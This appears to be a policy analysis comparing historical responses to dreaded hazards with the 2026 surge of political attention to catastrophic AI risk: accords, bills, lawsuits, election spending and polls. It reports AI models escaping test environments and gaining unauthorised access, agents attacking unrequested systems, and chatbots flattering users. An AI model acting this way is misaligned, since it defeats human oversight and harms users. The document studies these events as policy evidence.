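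Environmentalists may have proposed bolder measures while the public was alarmed, and bolder measures attract fewer votes, so the result doesn't prove that disasters turned politicians against regulation. The votes after Three Mile Island fit this explanation. Public support for building more nuclear plants had fallen from 57 to 46 per cent in about two months, but the House still rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. It approved $5 million more for training nuclear inspectors by 350 votes to 10. Alarm seems to have been enough to pass a cheap measure but not one that threatened an industry. Kahn's sample omits the vote on inspectors because the campaign group whose records he used did not count it as a key vote.

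### Treaties after nuclear accidents

Three nuclear accidents offer a separate test, because people dreaded all of them but only one led quickly to binding international law:

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious contamination abroad | No | Yes | No |
| Existing international agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main proposal | Cooperation and emergency help | Warning and emergency help | Safety targets for reactors |
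| Cost to countries with reactors | Low | Low | High for old reactors |
| Result | Voluntary guidelines | Two binding conventions | Non-binding declaration |

Governments had long treated reactor safety as a national matter because a power station, unlike a ship or an aeroplane, stays in one country. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, to have governments draft a treaty. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, recounts that officials expected a binding treaty to take too long, so they decided to start with non-binding guidelines. The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on sharing information in 1985.

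The Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe in April 1986, and the Soviet authorities said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station had detected it. Experts from 62 countries then drafted two conventions within five weeks, according to Watanabe's article *Multilateral conventions* in the IAEA's magazine. Governments adopted both that September. One requires a country to warn others about an accident that may affect them, and the other arranges emergency assistance.

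Comparing these conventions with the earlier proposal helps isolate the effect of cross-border harm. The proposals were similar, the same agency handled them, and neither would have cost much. The main change was that foreign governments now had contaminated land of their own and a clear grievance about not having been warned. But Chernobyl was also a far worse accident, and the drafters could build on the guidelines, so cross-border harm may not explain the whole difference.

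The IAEA probably helped governments agree on a treaty quickly after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had legal and technical staff whom both sides in the Cold War would work with. Without it, governments would have had to decide who should hold the talks before they could discuss a treaty. But the IAEA also existed at the time of the other accidents, so its existence can't explain why Chernobyl led to a treaty and they did not.

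The two conventions were a good response to the failure to warn other countries, but they did nothing to make another explosion less likely. The reactor had a dangerous design and lacked the protective shell common elsewhere. In a 1989 article included in the report on nuclear law, the lawyer Berthold Moser noted that 17 or 18 reactors of the same design were still running in the Soviet Union. Neither convention required any changes to those reactors.

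Countries did not agree on binding rules for safety itself until 1994. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires them to regulate their nuclear power stations and to report every three years for other members to criticise, but it has no penalties. The same accident, with the same harm abroad, therefore led to duties that were easy to meet within five months, and to more demanding ones only after eight years.

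The Fukushima accident exposed the weakness of that convention, under which Japan had reported in 2010 that it was meeting its obligations. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) describes Switzerland's proposal to add safety targets for both new and existing reactors. Most European countries supported the change because they had already required owners to keep upgrading old plants. The United States had relied on cheaper measures, and opponents argued that many older reactors would have to close.

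In February 2015 the members adopted a declaration of principles instead. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". The announcement on ENSI's website quotes him calling the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide. The description in Bloomberg fits the legal result better, because the declaration added no binding duty.

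Pandemics show that harm across borders and an existing agency, even together, are not enough to produce a quick, strong agreement. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, and the World Health Organization had coordinated epidemic responses for decades. Governments still took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025. The United States stayed out, the organisation got no power to enforce the agreement, and negotiators postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits from them. Governments disagreed about who should give up vaccines and money, and the dispute over where the virus came from added to the mistrust.

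Harm that crosses borders gives governments outside the responsible country a reason to demand action, roughly as visible victims do for voters. An existing agency is better understood as part of the fix, since it supplies the people and procedures needed to carry out a remedy. An expensive remedy remains difficult even when both are present.

### Few cases, and famous ones

The pattern in the twelve cases' scores is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the four well-targeted surges were spread at random among the cases, at least three would fall among the five with a ready fix about 15 per cent of the time. The pattern also depends on disputed scores. If the fix for CFCs were scored as mixed instead of high, two of the four surges with a ready fix would be well targeted, compared with two of the other eight.

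Fame creates a more serious problem, because hazards that nobody feared and nobody dealt with rarely enter the history books. Suppose that half of 100 imaginary hazards are dreaded and half are handled well, with no connection between the two, so that there are 25 of each combination. If historians forget the 25 that were neither dreaded nor handled well, the record will contain 50 dreaded hazards, half of them handled well, and 25 others, all handled well. Dread will appear to halve the chance of success, although it has no effect.

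Something like this may have happened here. People remember the asteroid search and the pause in recombinant DNA research partly because specialists acted, while hazards with similar features that specialists ignored are harder to find. Other comparisons have the same weakness. Matejova's *Silver Linings*, for example, studies how oil spills can change institutions by looking at some of the most influential spills. Nohrstedt and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including countries whether or not reform had followed.

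Several features also tend to occur together, so adding them up may count one influence twice. Visible victims can give rise to a constituency, as when parents of children killed by drunk drivers organized, and companies that oppose action often create disagreement about the cause. The cases also aren't fully independent, because Fukushima revived a German anti-nuclear movement that Chernobyl had already strengthened.

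The scores also benefit from hindsight. The Senate's panel believed in 1970 that a cure for cancer was within reach, so it would probably have scored the fix higher than someone who knows that the campaign found no general cure. Replacing CFCs also looked much harder in 1975 than it does now. Someone scoring either hazard at the time could have put it with the wrong group of cases.

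## What has the 2026 surge of attention to AI risk produced so far?

Some researchers had warned of catastrophic AI risk for decades, but it became a major political issue in the United States only in September 2026. By early December, it was possible to see what companies, politicians and donors had promised and begun, but too early to tell whether they had made a catastrophe less likely.

### A month of alarm

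In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The incidents injured nobody and did little financial damage. They were warning shots, meaning events short of catastrophe that reveal the danger of a much larger event.

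Congress did little at first. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still on its summer recess. Reuters had just reported another OpenAI incident, which company officials had known about for weeks but had not disclosed.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

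Coxon was giving an insider's judgement of the danger, and the summer's main incidents were already public, so the extra attention probably came more from who he was and how bluntly he spoke than from new evidence. He had also given up his shares in Anthropic, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so its abilities might grow faster than people could learn to control them. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

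His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, which is the only step Anthropic could take alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

### Who agreed, and who objected

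Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose AI company is part of SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slower or more coordinated approach. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". This promise is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued each company already has a reason to be careful, because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, said market forces made new laws unnecessary.

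Liability gives companies a real incentive to avoid harm that is moderate and easy to trace, but the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $500 billion can't pay out more than it has, so it has no more to lose by causing $5 trillion of damage than by causing $500 billion. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, was another opponent. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would favor it. A leading company can gain from rules that hold back its rivals, as DuPont expected to gain from a treaty on CFCs. But DuPont's motive did not make the treaty bad, and Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic too. The accusation is a reason to read the details of any rule a company proposes, and it turned out to be relevant to Anthropic's own draft bill.

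### What the companies have promised

Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Banks already have government supervisors who work this way. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic.

Permanent access should help evaluators learn of incidents sooner. Over the summer, outsiders learned of them when the companies chose to announce them or when reporters found out. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, which is one reason Amodei wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory.

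OpenAI also made some sacrifice by halting the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The next day Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that Congress might later turn the steps into law, but Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

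The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several with the government. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
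| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Models did this in the summer, so the promise closely matches a known failure.

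The arrangement for checking the controls is weaker. The auditors will arrive a month before the companies' internal standards have to exist. Unless the government or the auditors insist on something stricter, each auditor may only be checking whether a company follows its own rules. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

### The task force and the trade commission

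Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

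These subjects bear closely on catastrophic risk. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also took its first action in response to a new incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman. A reporting system could be valuable even if the task force does nothing else, because a company could no longer decide alone whether to tell the government about a failure. The work is far from finished. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force started with a 120-day deadline. That would fall in mid-February 2027.

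The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has powers that the task force lacks. In October it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission sought material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The inquiry began in the summer, so Coxon's resignation probably did not cause it.

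An FTC inquiry can establish whether a company misled its customers about safety. It is less suited to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build, because a company could describe a very dangerous model honestly. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, so he is helping to oversee a voluntary agreement with two companies that his agency is investigating.

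### Three bills, none of them law

Congress was already working on AI before September. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of the bills would have required developers of advanced models to report incidents and accept outside audits.

The alarm produced many more ideas. Members of Congress proposed a special committee on AI and promoted an existing bill to make developers include a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down a system. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said that a reported bill by John Thune, the Republican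 Senate leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, still seemed far from a deal.

By early December three proposals stood out. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
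|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |
| Republican sponsor | None on the revised version | None | One |
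| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with Amodei's concern about AI that builds its successors. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require a minimum of human oversight. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through actions the developers did not intend.

The Act's timetable is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. The danger that Amodei described might arrive earlier, between March and September 2027.

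Passing any of the bills will be difficult. The present Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, since nearly all the sponsors are Democrats. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

### Anthropic's own draft

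In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and it would not have required evaluators to be licensed.

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill drew wide criticism from safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

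That reply addresses the state laws but not the court test, which matters more for catastrophic risk. A government may have strong reasons to think a model is dangerous long before it can prove that disaster is close. In the leaded petrol case, a court ruled that the EPA did not have to meet a similar burden of proof, and Anthropic's draft would have reimposed that burden on the government.

Hashim also worried that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act and so prevent a stronger one. The mild cigarette warning law of 1965 blocked stricter rules in much the same way. The draft shows why a company's support for regulation in general reveals little about which rules it will accept. Amodei's public warning may still have been sincere, since a company may want a slower pace and still dislike giving officials broad powers over its products.

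### Lawsuits that pull in different directions

People have also gone to court over AI, with very different aims. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, arguing that the company leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. Even if the subscribers lose, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage meetings about the pace of AI development.

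In November, a group of nonprofits sued the leading developers to stop them from building more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings. Such a halt would directly address catastrophic risk, but to order it, a court would have to stretch a consumer law a long way, on the basis of harm that has not happened.

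Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Their suit adapts New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, so it continues an older effort to protect children online. It might make chatbots safer for teenagers, but it would do little to keep an advanced model under control.

### Money in the elections

Election spending was the only large effort that campaigners had carried out by December. Much of the attention went to Leading the Future, a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed most regulation of AI.

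By mid-October the PAC Leading the Future was struggling, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The PAC reported no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. The PAC had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

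Groups that favour regulation were spending more than before:

| Group | Sums reported in mid-October |
|---|---|
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million in spending |
| Public First, which Anthropic backs | A further $3 million for one Californian candidate's supporters |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported |

Hashim and Irwin concluded that the safety groups were willing to outspend their opponents. The sums in the table don't yet show this. They add up to $8.2 million, less than a third of what Leading the Future had spent, but they are only part of the safety groups' total.

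The public alarm seems to have changed the balance in this contest, though it did not create it. Leading the Future itself gave $200,000 in support to Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the kill switch bill. It is hard to tell what either side got for its money, because a candidate may win for reasons unrelated to AI, and a new member of Congress still has to choose between the bills.

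### Grants that depend on AI shares

Most of the grants for safety research that can be dated came before Coxon resigned. The research group Resolution received $160 million in July. On 24 August the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits to use its software (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the summer incident. This illustrates the value of paying specialists before a crisis, as did the British trial network that was ready for COVID-19. Nobody could have trained a group like Redwood in the few weeks that the investigation took.

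On 9 September, Coefficient Giving also published *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious new safety projects. It appeared the day after Coxon's posts, too soon for the grantmaker to have planned it in response.

Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That forecast covers every cause and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic has since done so. If 2.5 per cent of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1 billion a year.

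The drawback is that this money would come largely from the rising value of the companies that the researchers are meant to scrutinise. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. A commenter who put the question to Anthropic's model Claude got an estimate of 10 per cent, but thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that established donors such as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

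A foundation that owns $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year would cut its annual grants from $500 million to $100 million if the shares fell by 80 per cent. A far milder squeeze on the NIH's budget after 2003 left many young scientists without grants, so a cut this large could undo years of training.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if share prices fall because the technology has stopped improving. But they could also fall because rivals sell equally powerful models more cheaply, and then the danger would keep growing while the money for safety shrank. Strict limits on the pace of development could also lower share prices, so donors who support such limits might have less to give.

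### What did the attention cause?

The dates help to separate new effort from old. This table shows where each effort stood on 6 December and whether it was under way before Coxon's posts:

| Effort | Stage | Under way before 8 September? | Aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Promised | No | Yes |
| White House accord | Promised, with deadlines | In part | In part |
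| Super Intelligence Force | Begun | No | Mostly |
| FTC inquiry | Begun | Yes | In part |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | No | Yes |
| Suit to halt development | Begun | No | Yes |
| States' suit over minors | Begun | No | No |
| Election spending | Done | Yes | In part |
| Grants to Resolution and Redwood | Awarded | Yes | Yes |

Efforts that began after 8 September may have had causes other than the attention. Amodei gave the summer incident and the speed of progress as his reasons, and he might have published his essay without Coxon. The evidence that attention had an effect is stronger for the accord and the task force. Trump showed little wish to restrain AI companies, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears.

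Attention also changed some existing plans. The FRONTIER Act was public by July, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), but its main sponsor, Democrat Lori Trahan, later revised it. Republican Jay Obernolte, who had led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new one. Coxon's warning drew attention to a proposal to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before.

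The older efforts also matter because they gave politicians ideas to choose from when Kingdon's policy window opened in September. Much of what followed used these ideas, which were outside audits, incident reports and embedded evaluators. Politicians had no equally developed plan for limiting the pace of progress, and the first bill to attempt it appeared only in December.

### Size, fit and staying power

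Attention from 100 million people has so far produced mainly promises, proposals and investigations, which looks like a small response on the scale used for the twelve historical cases. Congress has passed no law on advanced AI since September. The grants to Resolution and Redwood total $196 million, but they are not part of the surge. Companies may be spending far more on safety themselves, but that money is hard to separate from the ordinary cost of making a product work.

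Much of the response fits the danger. A catastrophe from loss of control would require a model to pursue something its developers did not intend, be able to do great damage, and escape notice until it was too late to stop. Evaluators, auditors and incident reports would help people notice such a model, and limits on pace would delay dangerous abilities. Neither ensures that a model pursues what its developers intend, which is the unsolved problem of alignment. Amodei argues that researchers could use an extra year or two to work on it, since current models finally give them something realistic to study. The value of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how well they use the time.

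Some of the effort has gone to data centres instead of AI risk. After Coxon's warning, the only AI measure that House leaders scheduled for the following week was a bill on data centres, which house the computers that AI companies need. Many Americans don't want them nearby. At the meeting where the companies signed the safety accord, Trump also said that they had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or help lower energy costs. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions both the accord and the expansion in its headline. These promises may help the towns concerned, but faster construction would, if anything, speed up the development that Amodei wanted to slow.

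The states' suit against OpenAI is mainly about children. Jobs hardly feature in any of the main measures, although Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks of AI. So public alarm over catastrophe has not simply turned into action on more familiar complaints. Efforts on catastrophe and on those complaints differ in how far they have got. A bill on data centres was ready for a vote in September, while the strongest bill on catastrophic risk was still a draft in December.

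It is too early to know which efforts will last, but some have better prospects than others. The FTC can continue its inquiry even if the public loses interest, and the safety groups already have reason to prepare for the 2028 presidential election. The accord, by contrast, depends on the goodwill of six companies and a president who dislikes restrictions. Other issues also seem to be competing for Congress's time. When Huang appeared at hearings in both chambers in the first week of December, members mostly asked him whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, rather than about the risk of losing control of an AI system.

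The agreement with China is especially fragile. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, the kind of easy measure that countries adopted quickly after Chernobyl. A few days later Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

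## Does catastrophic AI risk share the features of the successes or of the failures?

By early December 2026 the alarm over AI had produced many promises but no federal law, and it may take years to learn whether any of the effort is useful. The six features give an earlier indication. The scores here describe AI in September 2026, when attention peaked, and follow the same rules as the twelve historical cases.

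### Fear of AI and fear of its users

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Many also seem to feel that the danger is beyond their control, since 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AI therefore scores high for dread, and nuclear power is the closest past case.

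Much of this fear predates September. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of adults in an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, about two thirds saw a moderate risk of this, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The two polls asked different questions, so wording may explain the gap. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of people thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

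What happened in September probably changed how much attention people paid to AI risk more than what they believed about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in June, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction was more concerned about something else.

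People also fear the misuse of AI more than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse could cause a catastrophe, for example if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, but many people may have had smaller harms in mind. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among 16 worries about AI in survey data from October 2025 that Travis M. described for the website Clearer Thinking. Politicians could respond to fears like these by punishing misuse, which would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

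The comparison with nuclear power fails in one important way because few people ever had a personal use for a reactor. In the Yahoo survey, by contrast, 85 per cent of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, which may be why most people don't want to give AI up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

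### Chatbot deaths and a catastrophe without victims

An AI catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can point to its victims. AI scores low on having identifiable victims, as CFCs and asteroids did. But some people have died after long conversations with chatbots, and their families have gone to court. Records of the conversations may survive, but if the person was already ill, it is hard to tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot.

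Attention to these deaths could draw effort away from catastrophic risk. Reporters can interview the parents, and remedies such as age checks and referrals to crisis lines are cheap and easy to explain. None of these remedies would stop a model from breaking into computer systems, but legislators who had passed a law on chatbots might feel that they had dealt with AI.

But the deaths are also evidence that companies can't fully control their products. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt work on superintelligence, make this point in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that chatbots still flattered their users in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis and suicide, even though developers had tried to train chatbots not to. A law that required incident reports,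 or made developers pay for harm they did not intend, would cover both chatbots and more dangerous systems. Congress did something similar in 1938, when it took a much broader bill and added a clause on the danger that had just killed people.

There is little sign so far that deaths linked to chatbots have crowded out work on catastrophic risk. State attorneys general have taken up the harm to minors, while the main bills in Congress concern advanced models. Concern about jobs may compete more strongly for attention. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

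### Can a warning shot work without deaths?

Some people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will persuade governments to prevent a large one. Others who share the worry doubt it would, and events in September 2026 partly test three of their arguments.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster persuades only people who already understand what it means. If software running hospital equipment began to kill patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people would have lost interest by the time investigators found the real cause. The campaigners conclude that they have to persuade people before a disaster happens.

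The polls fit this argument, because most Americans already thought AI might destroy humanity when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But the same people had heard about the summer's incidents with much less alarm, so preparation may be necessary but was not enough. It seems to have taken someone the public trusted to explain why the incidents mattered.

AI governance researchers set out another argument in 2026, listing eight conditions for an effective warning. The event must be likely to occur and must come early enough for governments to respond. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more AI, and a suitable policy must be ready. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus might kill millions and still fail as a warning, because investigators might never prove that AI had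 helped, and governments might call for better AI to design vaccines.

The incidents of 2026 passed the tests of attribution and backlash more easily than a pandemic would. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed what their models had done, so nobody could seriously dispute the cause. Shortly afterwards, 77 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted AI development to slow down or stop. The incidents were not vivid, since they hurt nobody, but Coxon gave the public a vivid threat by warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The public mood therefore seems able to change without deaths, though changing the law may still require them, since Congress had passed nothing by December.

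Yudkowsky and Soares argue that early AI disasters won't implicate superintelligence. An AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the people who misused it, or say that a smarter model would have refused to help. They compare this with COVID-19, when many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic, but governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

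The events of September are partial evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Weaker models misbehaved in the summer, and by mid-September politicians were discussing superintelligence, with some calling for a ban. But they had allowed for this possibility, writing that if a minor disaster did lead to a halt, it would probably be because people had already begun to worry about superintelligence.

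Their doubts about how leaders would respond look stronger. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that two weeks after Coxon's posts, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He had adopted the term but treated the technology as a prize. Quinnipiac's figures also suggest that many people would believe a company that blamed a disaster on human misuse. No AI disaster has yet killed large numbers of people, so the main prediction remains untested.

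### What researchers agree about

In the ozone and climate cases, it helped to distinguish agreement that a hazard is real from agreement about its size, cause and remedy. The same distinctions explain much of the apparent conflict between surveys of AI researchers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-known survey, from 2023, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

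A larger survey from University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that only about 3 per cent named a threat to human existence, compared with 11 per cent who named malicious use and 10 per cent who named other misuse. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something that is already happening.

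Either survey could have attracted an unusual group of people. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the 2023 survey, puts that survey's response rate at 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the London one. It also reports that researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent, which is good evidence that the result did not come only from people already alarmed about AI. But selection can matter a great deal. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50 per cent before the discussion began.

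Other critics object to the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not say how extinction would happen. His objection is a reason to distrust the exact number, but a weaker reason to dismiss the answers, because people can judge that a powerful technology is dangerous before they know which accident to expect.

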